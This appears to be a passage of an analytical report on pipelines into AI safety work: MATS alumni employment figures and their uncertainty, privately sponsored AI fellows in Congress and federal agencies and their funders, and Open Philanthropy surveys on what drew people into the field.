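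Career records are most reliable for showing where people work. In 2025 MATS counted more than 200 alumni at employers including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, AISI, the think tank RAND and Redwood Research. GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* names Google DeepMind, AISI and the US Senate among the places its alumni went that year.

Several of these employers also supply mentors, so a fellowship can work as a long job interview. In a testimonial for MATS's *We build the field of AI safety*, Johannes Treutlein credits MATS with matching him with the researcher Evan Hubinger. Treutlein now works at Anthropic, where Hubinger has led a team. This is one route from MATS to Anthropic, though Treutlein might have reached Anthropic another way.

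Clay estimated that about 4.5% of fellows, or around 30 people, work at frontier labs, the companies that build the most advanced AI models. This excludes fellows explicitly on safety teams, so the total share working at these companies must be higher. Clay was answering a reader who worried that programmes meant to make AI safer may also supply skilled staff to the companies creating the risk. The estimate doesn't show how far this happens, because the people it counts may work on security or policy as well as on making models more capable.

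### How many stay in the field

Clay also estimated that about 80% of the fellows in his dataset were working in AI safety. He warned that he had produced the employment figures quickly, using AI tools and his own judgement. When asked for his definition, he said he had been "eyeballing it". By his estimate, the profiles cover between a third and a half of all alumni. The missing alumni may well differ from the others, since someone who has gone back to ordinary software work has less reason to mention an AI safety fellowship.

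MATS's 2024 survey is the easiest to check because it reported its response rate. The 72 people who replied were 46% of the alumni of the first four cohorts, so there were about 157 alumni in all. Of those who replied, 78%, or 56 people, were doing *alignment* work, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend. Nobody knows from the survey what the other 85 were doing. If none of them worked on alignment, the true rate was 56 out of 157, or 36%. If all of them did, it was 141 out of 157, or 90%. In general:

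*lowest possible rate = response rate × reported rate = 0.46 × 0.78 ≈ 36%*

*highest possible rate = lowest possible rate + share who did not reply = 36% + 54% = 90%*

The true rate was probably between these extremes. If half of the missing alumni worked on alignment, it would be 63%. It was probably below 78%, because people who have left a field tend to be less interested in answering surveys about it.

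Outcomes in a smaller follow-up were less favourable. MATS contacted 36 fellows who had stayed for a four-month extension in 2024, and 18 answered about five months after the extension ended. Eleven were working full-time on AI safety and three had no job. Many had hoped to join a frontier lab, but MATS found no clear case of anyone with that plan succeeding. These fellows had passed two rounds of selection, so they should have had better prospects than most.

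| Record | Outcomes known for | Reported share in the field | Possible range for all alumni |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS survey, 2024 | 72 of about 157 | 78% | 36% to 90% |
| MATS extension follow-up, 2024 | 18 of 36 | 61%, full-time | 31% to 81% |
| Clay, if his profiles cover half of alumni | 647 | About 80% | 40% to 90% |
| Clay, if they cover a third | 647 | About 80% | 27% to 93% |

The ranges in the table allow only for missing people. They assume that everyone in each record was classified correctly.

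MATS surveyed its alumni again in the third quarter of 2025 and got 123 responses. *Where do MATS alumni go?* analyses them and warns that respondents were disproportionately engaged and successful. Of the 106 respondents in its breakdown by cohort, 33 came from the summer 2025 cohort, which was still under way or had just ended. In most cohorts, the breakdown puts at least 90% of respondents at AI safety organisations and at least 70% at frontier labs. These employment figures look unreliable because they are hard to reconcile with Clay's data or the 2024 follow-up.

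The answers about how MATS had helped are more believable. Thirty-two respondents mentioned better research or technical skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. MATS seems to help people get hired partly by vouching for them, although this is based on the alumni's own opinions of what helped.

### The changing 80%

The most widely repeated figure is that 80% of MATS alumni work in AI safety or security. On the podcast in January 2026, Kidd said that 80% of all 446 people who had completed the programme had gone on to permanent jobs in these fields. A few months earlier, MATS had applied the same percentage only to alumni who graduated before 2025. Its most recent cohort at that point had 98 people, so the figure can have covered at most 348 of the 446. Eighty percent of 348 is about 278 people, compared with about 357 for all 446.

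Leaving out recent graduates makes sense because about three-quarters of fellows continue into the MATS extension. A count taken a few months after the main programme would include them as working in AI safety simply because MATS was still supporting them.

By late 2026, MATS was reporting that 79% of its alumni worked in the field and that it had more than 700 alumni. Two years earlier, it had said that it was researching where each alumnus ended up, mostly from public information, and would share the results separately. The percentages it published after that didn't include how many alumni it had traced, so we can't calculate a range like the ones in the table.

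The figures also depend on what counts as a job. The 78% in the 2024 survey combined 49% working or interning on alignment with 29% doing independent research. If only the first group counts, the possible range for all alumni falls to 23–77%. On the podcast, Kidd said some of the 80% were also independent researchers, with grants from funders such as Coefficient Giving and the Long-Term Future Fund. Fellows in the 2024 extension generally got their funding from the same two sources. Some people who "stayed in the field" may therefore have stayed because the same funding network paid for their next step.

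What counts as safety work is also debatable. Kidd himself said that "all safety work is capabilities work". His example was a training method that uses people's ratings of a model's answers. Researchers developed it partly to make AI safer, but it also helped make chatbots commercially useful. MATS might classify someone improving that method at an AI company as a safety researcher, while a critic of the company might disagree. Only one respondent to the 2024 survey (1.4%) reported working on AI capabilities, but respondents chose their own labels.

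Better definitions would take some work, but MATS could fix much of the non-response problem with little effort by tracing a random sample of the alumni who didn't reply. Suppose it had picked 30 of the 85 who didn't reply in 2024, found all of them, and learned that 15 worked on alignment. The best estimate of the share of the whole group working on alignment would then be 63%, and the plausible range would shrink from 36–90% to roughly 55–71%. This would take 30 LinkedIn searches and perhaps a few emails.

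## Sponsored staff in legislatures and government agencies

Research fellowships such as MATS mostly lead to laboratories and nonprofits, but other fellowships lead into government. In the United States, an outside body can pay the salary of someone who advises a senator or works in a federal agency. The practice is much older than the debate about AI. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, analysed 2,014 reports on Senate fellows going back to 1988. Universities, scientific organisations, think tanks and industry groups sponsor fellows in Congress. POGO has also sponsored fellows, one working for a Republican and another for a Democrat.

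### How a sponsored post works

The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a Washington nonprofit, places specialists in AI, biotechnology and other new technologies. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) describes the application process and training for fellows who start work in summer 2027. Applicants answer written questions, attend interviews, supply references and do a short paid work test. Those selected train part-time and remotely from January to March, learning how the federal government works and how to write policy memos. They then spend a weekend in Washington meeting people who work on technology policy.

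Fellows look for a host in April and May. Each fellow chooses which offices to approach, and Horizon makes introductions, comments on applications and helps with interview preparation. Most fellows get several offers. Once the placement begins, Horizon pays the fellow and the host directs the work. Fellows get $130,000 a year plus $17,000 in place of benefits. Their first term lasts 12 months and they can renew for another. Junior fellows, who get $78,000, can go only to think tanks.

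The sponsor, the fellow and the host therefore each control part of the process. A senator's chief of staff can turn down any fellow or keep one away from a bill, but chooses from people Horizon has already selected and trained. A donor who wanted to influence policy through fellowships would probably gain more from helping to choose the fellows or the training speakers than from calling a fellow on Capitol Hill.

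### The legal basis

Members of the House of Representatives may not supplement their official budgets with private money, according to *Volunteers, Interns, Fellows, and Detailees*, a chapter of the House Ethics Committee's ethics manual. An advisory opinion from the late 1970s extended the ban to privately paid services. However, the committee makes an exception for fellowships that mainly educate the fellow rather than help the office, and that give no undue advantage to special interests. Fellows in mid-career programmes may also keep drawing a salary from their employer, according to a passage of the manual that POGO quotes.

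AI fellowships do not fit this exception neatly. Their sponsors argue that Congress badly needs the fellows' knowledge, but the more a fellow helps the office, the harder it is to describe the post as mainly educational.

In the Senate, a fellow's supervisor must tell the Ethics Committee who pays the fellow and how much. POGO asked the House to adopt a similar rule because it had none. In a list of proposals to Congress, POGO also recommended that both chambers enforce their rules, put disclosure forms online and bar former fellows from lobbying their old office for a year. Enforcement matters because POGO's 2016 investigation found poor compliance with the existing rules and several apparent conflicts of interest. Where a chamber keeps no records of fellows, outsiders depend on what sponsors and offices choose to publish.

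The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets federal agencies borrow staff from other governments, universities and some nonprofits. An assignment can last up to two years. OPM, the federal personnel office, leaves agencies to certify the nonprofits they work with. Under the regulation (eCFR), a nonprofit must offer advice, research, education or similar services to governments or universities as one of its principal functions. A technology company couldn't qualify, but it could donate to a nonprofit that did. Agencies can also hire fellows through Schedule A(r), which the Federation of American Scientists' *Flexible Hiring Resources for Federal Managers* (2023) covers alongside the Act.

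News reports, such as *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023), tend to cite the 1970 Act for congressional fellows as well. But the House manual permits these fellows under exceptions to the chamber's own rule, so the Act's safeguards are a poor guide to what happens in a congressional office.

### Horizon and its donors

Horizon began inside Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving. Horizon co-founder Remco Zwetsloot explains in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023) that he had never run a nonprofit and had no legal entity, so Open Philanthropy incubated the fellowship. It also gave almost $3 million for the 2022 cohort. Zwetsloot had previously recruited staff for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Georgetown University think tank whose main funder was also Open Philanthropy.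 Many applicants there understood the technology but had no policy experience, which made them risky to hire.

Politico brought the arrangement to wide attention in October 2023 when it reported, in Lazzaro's summary, that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, relied on three senators to lead on AI legislation, and each had one of these fellows working on AI or a closely related issue. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had proposed licensing AI companies, had a fellow who had come straight from OpenAI. Critics feared that the fellows would steer Congress towards long-term risks and away from rules that would constrain companies sooner.

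Senators who lead on AI would probably end up with AI fellows even if no donor had tried to put them there, because fellows and offices choose each other. If ten fellows had gone to ten of the 100 Senate offices at random, the probability that all three of these senators would get one is about 1 in 1,350, so the result is very unlikely to be chance. But suppose, to use invented numbers, that only 12 offices wanted an AI fellow, including these three, and ten of the 12 got one. The probability would then be 55%.

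Open Philanthropy and Horizon both denied that the donor chose or directed anyone. According to The New American, a conservative magazine, Open Philanthropy spokesman Mike Levine said that Horizon was a separate organisation whose founders had worked as consultants to Open Philanthropy until they could set up their own legal entity. He denied that Open Philanthropy had a say in screening, training or placement. Zwetsloot said that he had run the project independently from the start and that Horizon refuses money from donors who appear to want specific policy outcomes. These statements are consistent with each other, but they come from the two parties with the most reason to make them. Even if accurate, they may not rule out donor influence, because a donor that picks a founder it already knows and trusts may not need to pick the fellows.

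In 2025, the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* counted nine Horizon fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, with others in the White House and the Defense and Commerce departments. A source close to Horizon told the newspaper that fellows held a wide range of views, and some had published essays against the apocalyptic arguments about AI. The party balance is good evidence that Horizon is not partisan. It is weaker evidence about Horizon's policy aims, because a donor who wanted tighter controls on chip exports to China, which have support in both parties, would want fellows in both.

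Horizon has grown since then, and by July 2026 it described a community of more than 100 current and former fellows. It was also adding a senior level that pays at least $190,000. A separate AI Rapid Response Fellowship, advertised by Opportunity Desk, places experienced people in executive branch offices as soon as possible to work on AI security. Horizon says it takes no policy positions. That may be true of individual bills, but it sets priorities when it decides that the government urgently needs more staff for AI security and not for AI and employment.

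Horizon's career figures are impressive but hard to interpret. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, written when the programme had placed just over 50 people, reports that everyone who had finished was still in policy or public service. Horizon now says that more than 90% of its alumni moved into full-time policy or government roles after the fellowship, but that figure doesn't show how long they stayed. Zwetsloot explained that Horizon also recruits people who will accept government pay in the long run, much as MATS uses its stipend to attract committed researchers. Founders Pledge thought it was too early to judge the effect on careers with confidence, though every fellow it interviewed said Horizon had meaningfully influenced their decision to enter public service.

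Horizon's current donors are hard to identify. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, compiled from tax filings, lists $30.1 million in grants between 2022 and 2024, including $11.8 million from Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna. But Grantable's financial data put Horizon's total revenue for those years, including investment income, at only $29.4 million, so the list must count some money twice or put it in the wrong period. For example, it dates the Good Ventures grant to 2023, but Horizon's 2022 revenue exactly equals that grant plus $100,000 from Open Philanthropy Action Fund.

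Those two payments make up 41% of Horizon's revenue over the three years. Moskovitz and Tuna's share could be higher, because about 59% of the listed money came through donor-advised funds, whose records omit the original donor's name. In 2024, two such funds supplied $10.9 million, more than four-fifths of that year's revenue. Horizon told the Examiner that its donors span the ideological spectrum, and fundsforNGOs, a fundraising site, reports that Horizon accepts no government or corporate money. Publishing the names behind its two largest gifts of 2024 would support those claims better than further assurances of independence.

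### Technology companies and other sponsors

In December 2023, Politico reported on another group of AI fellows, this one partly funded by companies. The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) had long placed scientists in government. According to *MS and Google Allegedly Bypass Salary Payments to AI Researchers*, Asia Business Daily's summary of Politico's findings, AAAS sent six AI specialists to Senate offices, including Schumer's. Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia supplied about 35% of the programme's money, enough to cover roughly two of the six. Google and OpenAI had never funded AAAS's technology programmes before.

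The idea came from Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who was advising OpenAI. He proposed it to the head of AAAS over dinner in July 2023, and AAAS decided within weeks to go ahead. Mundie said it was a personal initiative that he never discussed with any company he worked for, although he told some "friends", who made their own decisions about funding it. An AAAS official said the companies could not influence whom it hired or where the fellows worked.

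This closely resembles Horizon's history. In each case, someone close to the donors helped start the programme, a nonprofit chose the fellows, and everyone involved said that the donors stayed out of it. The known shares are also close, at 35% for the five companies and 41% for the payments linked to Open Philanthropy. The companies had a more direct commercial interest, since new laws could limit what they sold. Open Philanthropy's interest was mainly in which risks the government took seriously, although Moskovitz also held a stake in Anthropic.

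Tim Stretton of POGO objected to both programmes as conflicts of interest. He told the Examiner that the AI industry was inserting its staff into Congress. That description fits the AAAS cohort better than Horizon, which says it refuses corporate money. The general objection to private sponsors is harder to dismiss, although it would also apply to POGO's own fellows.

AAAS has since made the programme a regular part of its fellowships. People can now apply directly to what Vanderbilt University School of Medicine calls the Legislative Branch Cohort in AI. The 35% figure is for the first cohort and may no longer hold.

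TechCongress, an older programme, places technologists directly with members and committees. TechCongress' *Where They're Serving* announces its 16th cohort, 15 people who began work in both chambers in 2026 on subjects including AI, privacy, export controls and energy. One, a former Army officer and weapons analyst, went to the House Select Committee on China, and another, a Marine veteran with experience in AI strategy, went to Senator Mike Rounds. Offices that want technical help evidently take it from more than one sponsor, since Horizon has also placed a fellow with that committee and Rounds was one of the three senators with Open Philanthropy-funded fellows in 2023.

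Horizon also funds the other two sponsors. Impala's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, another compilation of tax data, lists grants of $240,000 to TechCongress's foundation and $150,000 to AAAS. Treating the three programmes as rival networks would miss this connection. But the grants alone don't make TechCongress or AAAS part of an effective altruist plan, just as AAAS's corporate donors don't make Horizon part of the technology industry.

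### RAND, NIST and the British alternative

A donor can also reach government through a think tank that officials consult. RAND, a large research organisation that works for many federal agencies, received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy in 2023 for AI and biosecurity, according to Politico. Its chief executive, Jason Matheny, founded CSET and once sat on Horizon's advisory board. The Washington Examiner reports that Matheny told an internal meeting in October 2023 that RAND's analyses had "informed new export controls and a key executive action" that the White House was about to announce. Matheny had good reason to stress RAND's importance to his colleagues, but he was also unusually well placed to know whether its work had influenced these policies.

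Two months later, Republican and Democratic leaders of the House Science Committee wrote to NIST, the US standards agency, about its plans to fund outside research on AI safety. Politico reported that RAND was the intended recipient. The lawmakers complained that NIST had not explained how it would select researchers, and criticised the quality of much AI safety research. According to Lazzaro, the same committee had an Open Philanthropy-funded fellow that October. The letter would be very hard to explain if placing a fellow gave a donor control over an office. It doesn't rule out weaker influence, since the fellow may have had no part in the letter or may have softened it.

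Britain has tried to bring more AI expertise into government itself. Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap* describes fellowships at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology that encourage people from industry to spend a year in the public sector. The AI Security Institute also has exemptions from normal civil service pay limits. Higher public pay reduces one possible conflict of interest by removing the need for a sponsor, but secondments create another because a secondee from an AI company may still expect to return there.

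### From a placement to a policy

It is fairly easy to show that a fellow worked in an office. To show that the placement affected policy, a researcher also needs evidence that the fellow worked on a particular bill or rule and that this work changed its text. Most published evidence falls far short of this.

The most suggestive case is Senator Jim Banks's office. While hosting a Horizon fellow in 2025, it joined Elizabeth Warren's office in drafting letters raising concerns about the chipmaker Nvidia's dealings with China. Banks then introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would give American customers priority over foreign ones for advanced chips, and legislators added it to the Senate's version of the annual defence bill. The Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped shape the bill, but the office didn't respond.

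The timing would make sense if the fellow influenced the bill, but it would make equal sense if Banks already wanted to be tough on China and looked for someone who understood chips. Evidence of Banks's position before the fellow arrived would help to distinguish between these explanations.

Horizon's own profiles are better evidence of what fellows worked on. One fellow placed with the House Foreign Affairs Committee did work "supporting export controls", and another at the Commerce Department's export control bureau researched whether such controls could reduce combined AI and biological risks. Both received offers to stay in government. "Supporting" could mean arguing for export controls or just helping the committee with its work on them. As the Examiner describes them, neither profile identifies a provision the fellow wrote.

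The same test should apply to company influence. Shaw (2026), in *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants*, reports that an industry nonprofit flew a dozen congressional aides to Austin, where the aides met executives and lobbyists from Google, Nvidia, Dell, Samsung and other companies that wanted Congress to override state AI laws. According to the headline, staff drafting the federal bill took part, which is a closer connection to specific legislation than any of the fellowship cases show. But this contact doesn't show whether the drafters changed anything afterwards.

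| Case | Presence in an office | Work on a policy | Changed text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon fellows, 2023 | Yes | AI or related issues | No evidence |
| Horizon fellow, House Foreign Affairs | Yes | Export controls | No evidence |
| Horizon fellow, Banks's office | Yes | Unknown | No evidence |
| AAAS fellows, 2023 | Yes | AI regulation in general | No evidence |
| TechCongress fellows, 2026 | Yes | AI among many subjects | No evidence |
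| RAND analyses, 2023 | None needed | Export controls and an executive action | Its chief executive claimed influence |
| Industry trip to Austin, 2026 | A visit by aides | A federal AI bill | No evidence |

Successive drafts of a bill could fill some of these gaps, especially alongside a fellow's memo containing wording that later appeared in the bill. Even that might not show whether the bill would have been different without the fellow. Suppose Ana, one of the two invented aides, wrote a section requiring companies to report security breaches. If her committee had decided to include such a section before she arrived, the fellowship may have affected the wording but not the policy. If no one there had thought of it, her influence would be much greater. Distinguishing these cases would probably require interviews with the other staff.

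Fellows can also matter in ways that don't show up in the text of a bill. They can explain a technical point before a hearing or persuade a member to drop an unworkable idea. One early Horizon fellow helped run a federal programme that gave out free COVID tests and masks, in an office that might otherwise have struggled to find staff. Counting only changed texts would miss this work, so the table is better evidence of what reporters have documented than of how much influence fellows have.

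### Who would advise Congress otherwise?

Defenders of these programmes usually argue that Congress has too few people who understand AI and would otherwise rely on lobbyists. Irwin (2026), in *Is a new job in Rep. Moran’s office a sign...*, reports that, as of October, no aide employed directly by a House member appeared to work only on AI. Members get most of their technical knowledge from committee staff, and the party in power hires most of those staff. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that trains congressional staff, told Transformer that aides come to him because their boss "wants to do something on AI" and has given them no other direction.

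Companies have plenty of money to fill that gap. Anthropic and OpenAI spent a combined $6 million on lobbying in 2025, Google spent $16.5 million and Meta $26 million, though not all of Google's and Meta's spending concerned AI. Horizon's total spending in 2024 was $5.2 million. If the alternative to a Horizon fellow is a company briefing, an office may well get more independent advice from the fellow, whatever the donor's views. This is a good argument for accepting help from philanthropists in the short term. It is weaker for the AAAS cohort, because five of its funders were the kind of company whose influence an independent adviser is supposed to counterbalance.

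It is also an argument for more technical staff, whoever pays them. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, broadly welcomes private fellowships but asks why Congress depends on outsiders when it could hire experts itself. Zwetsloot largely agrees, and told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that fellowships are not a long-term solution and that the government needs this expertise permanently.

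Congress once had much more technology expertise of its own. From 1972 until the 1990s, its Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) produced about 750 reports under a politically balanced board of legislators. A newer technology team at the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, has grown from 49 people to more than 100, but Kosar doesn't consider it a full replacement for the OTA.

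Some members have started to act on their own. Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican who has introduced a bill that would require AI companies to report dangerous capabilities and security breaches, is recruiting a fellow to work only on AI in his personal office. Rebuilding the OTA would cost much more. One estimate puts it at close to $100 million a year, about twice what Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic together spent on lobbying in 2025. Kosar points out that this would be tiny beside total federal spending. But he says few politicians want to argue for it because voters tend to think Congress already has too many staff.

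## How people in the field describe their own entry

Career records show where people went after a programme, but not what drew them towards AI. Open Philanthropy asked people about this in two detailed surveys, with 217 respondents in 2020 and 329 in 2023. The team that ran the surveys also makes the organisation's capacity-building grants, and it wanted to find out which kinds of spending had worked.

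### Whom Open Philanthropy asked

The 2020 survey was invitation-only. Rose explains in *Introduction & Takeaways* that most invitations went to people whom the funder or its advisers knew and expected to have especially valuable careers. As a rough test, advisers were to recommend someone only if they would give up a $150,000 donation to their second-favourite organisation to stop that person from being shut out of the field for good. Some of the advisers worked at organisations that the survey then asked about.

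Many respondents worked on AI, but others worked on pandemic prevention or on growing the EA movement, and a substantial fraction hadn't yet decided what to work on. The results therefore describe a broader group than AI researchers and policy staff.

About 90% of those invited took part, compared with 46% for MATS's 2024 alumni survey. The 90% rate is high for a form that probably took around three hours, though the $200 payment may have helped. Missing replies are therefore a small problem here, much smaller than the choice of whom to invite.

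The survey began with an open question asking respondents to list whatever had, since they were teenagers, increased the good they could expect to do, compared with people of similar ability and background. Each then picked the four most important factors. This produced 867 listings, which ranged from particular conversations to a supportive family. About 45 to 50% were clearly tied to EA or to adjacent communities such as the rationalists. The rationalists are a mostly online movement concerned with clear reasoning, and some of them worried about AI very early.

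The question was about doing good, though, not entering a field, so a respondent could reasonably list a statistics degree that made them better at a job they would have taken anyway.

The percentage is also easy to misread, because it is a share of listings, not of people. If 47% of listings were tied to EA and scattered at random among respondents, about 92% of respondents would have at least one among their four. If instead some respondents listed only EA-tied items and the rest listed none, the share of people could be as low as 47%.

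### How the question changes the answer

Open Philanthropy then showed the same people a list of 34 organisations, writers and meeting places, nearly all connected with EA or the rationalists. Respondents rated how much each had helped or hindered them. "Slightly helped" earned one point, "helped" three and "helped a lot" ten, with matching negative scores for hindrance. They also named the three items on the list that had helped them most.

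The two approaches gave quite different rankings. Open Philanthropy itself came first or second when respondents worked from the list, but 13th or 15th when they wrote their own answers. Local and student EA groups came first in the written answers, or tied for first with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, but came only fourth or seventh when respondents worked from the list.

A list can remind people of something important that they had forgotten, but it can also lead them to answer an easier question, such as whether they like an organisation. In a sample of 50 respondents, about a fifth gave inconsistent answers, ranking an item from the list higher than an influence they had earlier counted among the four most important in their lives. Open Philanthropy's own score is also doubtful because some respondents may have given it credit for other items on the list that it funded.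 It could also see who had written each response, which might have affected the answers of anyone hoping for a grant. The survey team suggested that readers should perhaps mostly ignore Open Philanthropy's ranking.

The team also produced weighted versions of the results, in which each respondent's answers counted in proportion to the altruistic value of their career, as estimated by a small group of advisers. In a hypothetical example, nine respondents, each with a weight of 10, credit a student group, and one with a weight of 200 credits an employer. The student group gets 90% of the unweighted answers but only 31% of the weighted ones.

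OpenAI did much better on the weighted measures because its employees tended to receive high weights and to say that their employer had increased the good they could do. This is close to circular, since advisers may have rated those careers highly partly because the people worked at OpenAI. Someone who thinks OpenAI has made the world more dangerous would want to make some of those weights negative.

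The team recommended trusting its measures about equally. Rose reports that 80,000 Hours, the Centre for Effective Altruism (which runs the movement's main conferences), local and university groups, and the writings of Nick Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Peter Singer did well on most of these measures. The team had thought a few efforts might be more than 100 times as influential as the rest, but the differences were smaller.

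On the one measure that allowed the comparison, respondents gave about 30% of the credit to direct contact with particular people and 40% to organisations. Much of what they valued was therefore advice, introductions and friendship, which wouldn't appear in a grant database, although donors may have paid for the places where people met.

### What people named in 2023

Open Philanthropy's second survey covered people who worked on global catastrophic risks or seemed likely to, including staff at AI companies and policy organisations. Respondents were again asked for the four most important influences, this time on their current careers, and 60% named at least one programme or organisation that the team was funding.

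| Influence named without prompting | Respondents (of 329) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| University groups | 82 | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | 66 | 20% |
| EA conferences | 38 | 12% |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing | 37 | 11% |
| William MacAskill's writing | 17 | 5% |
| Open Philanthropy | 14 | 4% |
| The forum LessWrong | 12 | 4% |
| Redwood Research | 9 | 3% |
| MATS | 6 | 2% |

The 60% can't be compared with the 45 to 50% from 2020. It is a share of people, and it leaves out anything the team wasn't funding, so it would miss someone who named only Yudkowsky's essays. It may also overstate the effect of grants, since a person who joined a student group years before Open Philanthropy started funding it would presumably still count.

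MATS ranks surprisingly low for a programme that so many safety researchers have attended. This must be partly because it had been running for less than two years at the start of 2023. It also tends to take people who already want to work on AI safety, and when they describe how they entered the field, they will often think first of a book or a friend at university.

### Why asking entrants isn't enough

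Both surveys covered people who had entered the field or seemed likely to, and left out nearly everyone who encountered the same influences but did something else. Researchers call this problem *selection on the outcome*. Rose acknowledges it and calls the 2020 results "primarily data about success stories".

Suppose 1,000 students at a university are interested in AI, and 600 of them join a campus group. If 5% of members and 5% of non-members later go to work on AI safety, that makes 30 people from the group and 20 from outside it. Someone who surveys only these 50 will find that 60% belonged to the group. Many of those members may sincerely call it a major influence on their lives, even though joining did not change anyone's chance of entering the field.

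The group could even discourage people from entering the field. If 4% of 600 members and 6% of 400 non-members enter, 24 people will enter from each population, and half of all entrants will still have been members.

The missing number is the share of the whole pool that met the influence. If *s* is the share among entrants and *m* the share among everyone who might have entered, then:

*relative chance of entry = [s ÷ (1 − s)] × [(1 − m) ÷ m]*

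When *s* and *m* are both 60%, the answer is 1, as in the first example. If only 20% of the 1,000 students had joined, members would be six times as likely to enter as the others.

This calculation partly supports Open Philanthropy's case. A quarter of its 2023 respondents named a university group, though few students ever join an EA group. If 1% of comparable students do, members are about 33 times as likely to enter the field as other students. Members very likely do enter more often, but students who spend an evening a week discussing existential risk were probably unusual before they joined, so some of the difference must be a selection effect, though the surveys can't show how much.

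These surveys are also poor at detecting harm. In 2020, organisations and writings associated with the rationalists drew negative reactions more often than others did, but those reactions came from people who had stayed. Anyone whom a rationalist meeting had driven away for good would not have been invited to respond.

Individual stories can help separate the possible effects. Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team later collected several from people whose work it admired. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, received Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in his first week of university in 2015. He then studied machine learning to work on AI safety, and received a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund in 2022. He had been heading for the field for years before he attended MATS in 2023, so MATS can hardly have recruited him. But it may have affected what he did in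 the field, because during the programme he concluded that nobody was testing AI models for a kind of deception that worried him, and he founded Apollo to do it.

Max Nadeau's case looks more like recruitment. He had believed since high school that human-level AI was coming, but he didn't know that anyone worked on making it safe. Someone he met at a retreat offered him a teaching post at a training camp run by Redwood Research. He expected to be in the area for three days but stayed for six weeks, and an internship and a job at Open Philanthropy followed. Another person's account is one of acceleration. They credited a grant and the GovAI fellowship with starting their career in AI governance, but thought they would probably have got there eventually without either. All three people might give the same answer in a survey of top influences.

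### How a community passes on its beliefs

Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues approached the same community from outside and much more critically. Their 2024 article in the journal *First Monday* is about how people in AI safety come to share beliefs and ways of judging evidence. Ahmed said on *Episode 101* of the philosophy podcast Overthink that the researchers started with the grants of the FTX Future Fund, a philanthropy created by FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, and looked early on at 80,000 Hours.

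The article examines four kinds of activity and argues that they reinforce each other: career advice and online forums, forecasts about AI, safety research papers, and prize competitions. 80,000 Hours, for example, ranks problems by how important, tractable and neglected they are, and lists jobs that might help. A student who takes its advice will find forums where people post research without peer review and quickly build on one another's work. Forecasts that powerful AI is only a few years away make the work feel urgent, and a prize can pay a newcomer to take up a question that a sponsor has chosen. Members of this community bring its ideas with them when they take jobs in companies, universities and policy organisations.

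Ahmed told Overthink that people drawn into the field had often studied computer science, engineering, mathematics, statistics, physics or philosophy, and that many had read the same few books by Bostrom, MacAskill and Toby Ord. This fits the surveys well. A funder with good reason to favor these institutions and a group strongly critical of them identified many of the same ones, so there is little reason to doubt that they are common routes into AI safety.

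It is less clear whether shared funding and affiliations produce uniform beliefs. Ahmed found most of her interviewees earnest, and said that not all of them considered themselves effective altruists or longtermists. For years she had met people who wore clothing with EA logos but said they just liked the community. Their opinions cannot be reliably inferred from that affiliation. *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024), a podcast interview with Ahmed and other researchers, similarly describes some computer science professors who used Future Fund grants to take a term off teaching and thought of the money as a grant like any other.

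Another difficulty is that Ahmed and colleagues studied places where members of the community gather, so they were bound to find a lot of overlap. They chose not to examine parallel communities, such as AI ethics, in any depth. Without that comparison, it's hard to say which features of AI safety are unusual, since most new fields have a reading list, a few generous patrons and somewhere for newcomers to meet. The article can still be a good description of how ideas spread within the field.

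Ahmed and colleagues' article appeared in a special issue on power and AI, whose editors told Hendrix that the contributors had reviewed one another's papers. Several of the papers had been hard to publish because earlier reviewers thought them too negative or too sweeping about the people they described. The editors disagreed, saying the work was empirical. They didn't say which papers had drawn the complaint, so this article may not have been one of them. But friendly reviewers are a weakness in any research, and this article is partly about a community that reviews its own work.

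Ahmed also told Hendrix that the community has the opposite of a culture of disclosure, and described forum posts that advised people not to mention a project's links to EA. Such posts are good evidence that some members wanted to hide a connection, but weaker evidence about the field as a whole, whose largest funder publishes most of its grants.

More recently, Ahmed has studied how these ideas reach the public. She told UCLA DataX's *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed* that about a fifth of the people on *TIME*'s annual list of the 100 most influential people in AI have come from the safety field. In her view, this can make a niche set of ideas look like a consensus. It might, but judging whether a fifth is too many requires some estimate of how many influential people the safety field has.

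### The argument about insularity

By late 2025, people inside AI safety were making some of the same complaints. Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, published a long article describing researchers who live with, date and work alongside one another, and who hire people they know. Alex Altair, who was choosing members for a new research team, said that recruiting an acquaintance was much easier because a stranger had to be vetted. When two applicants are equally good, the one who has met the recruiter socially may need less vetting, so homophily can affect careers without anyone intending it.

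Existing relationships can affect where researchers publish. To join the Alignment Forum, where many safety researchers post their work, people must first earn the trust of existing members, and a job in the field isn't enough. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, asked researchers outside universities why they didn't publish in the usual machine learning venues. A common answer was that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to.

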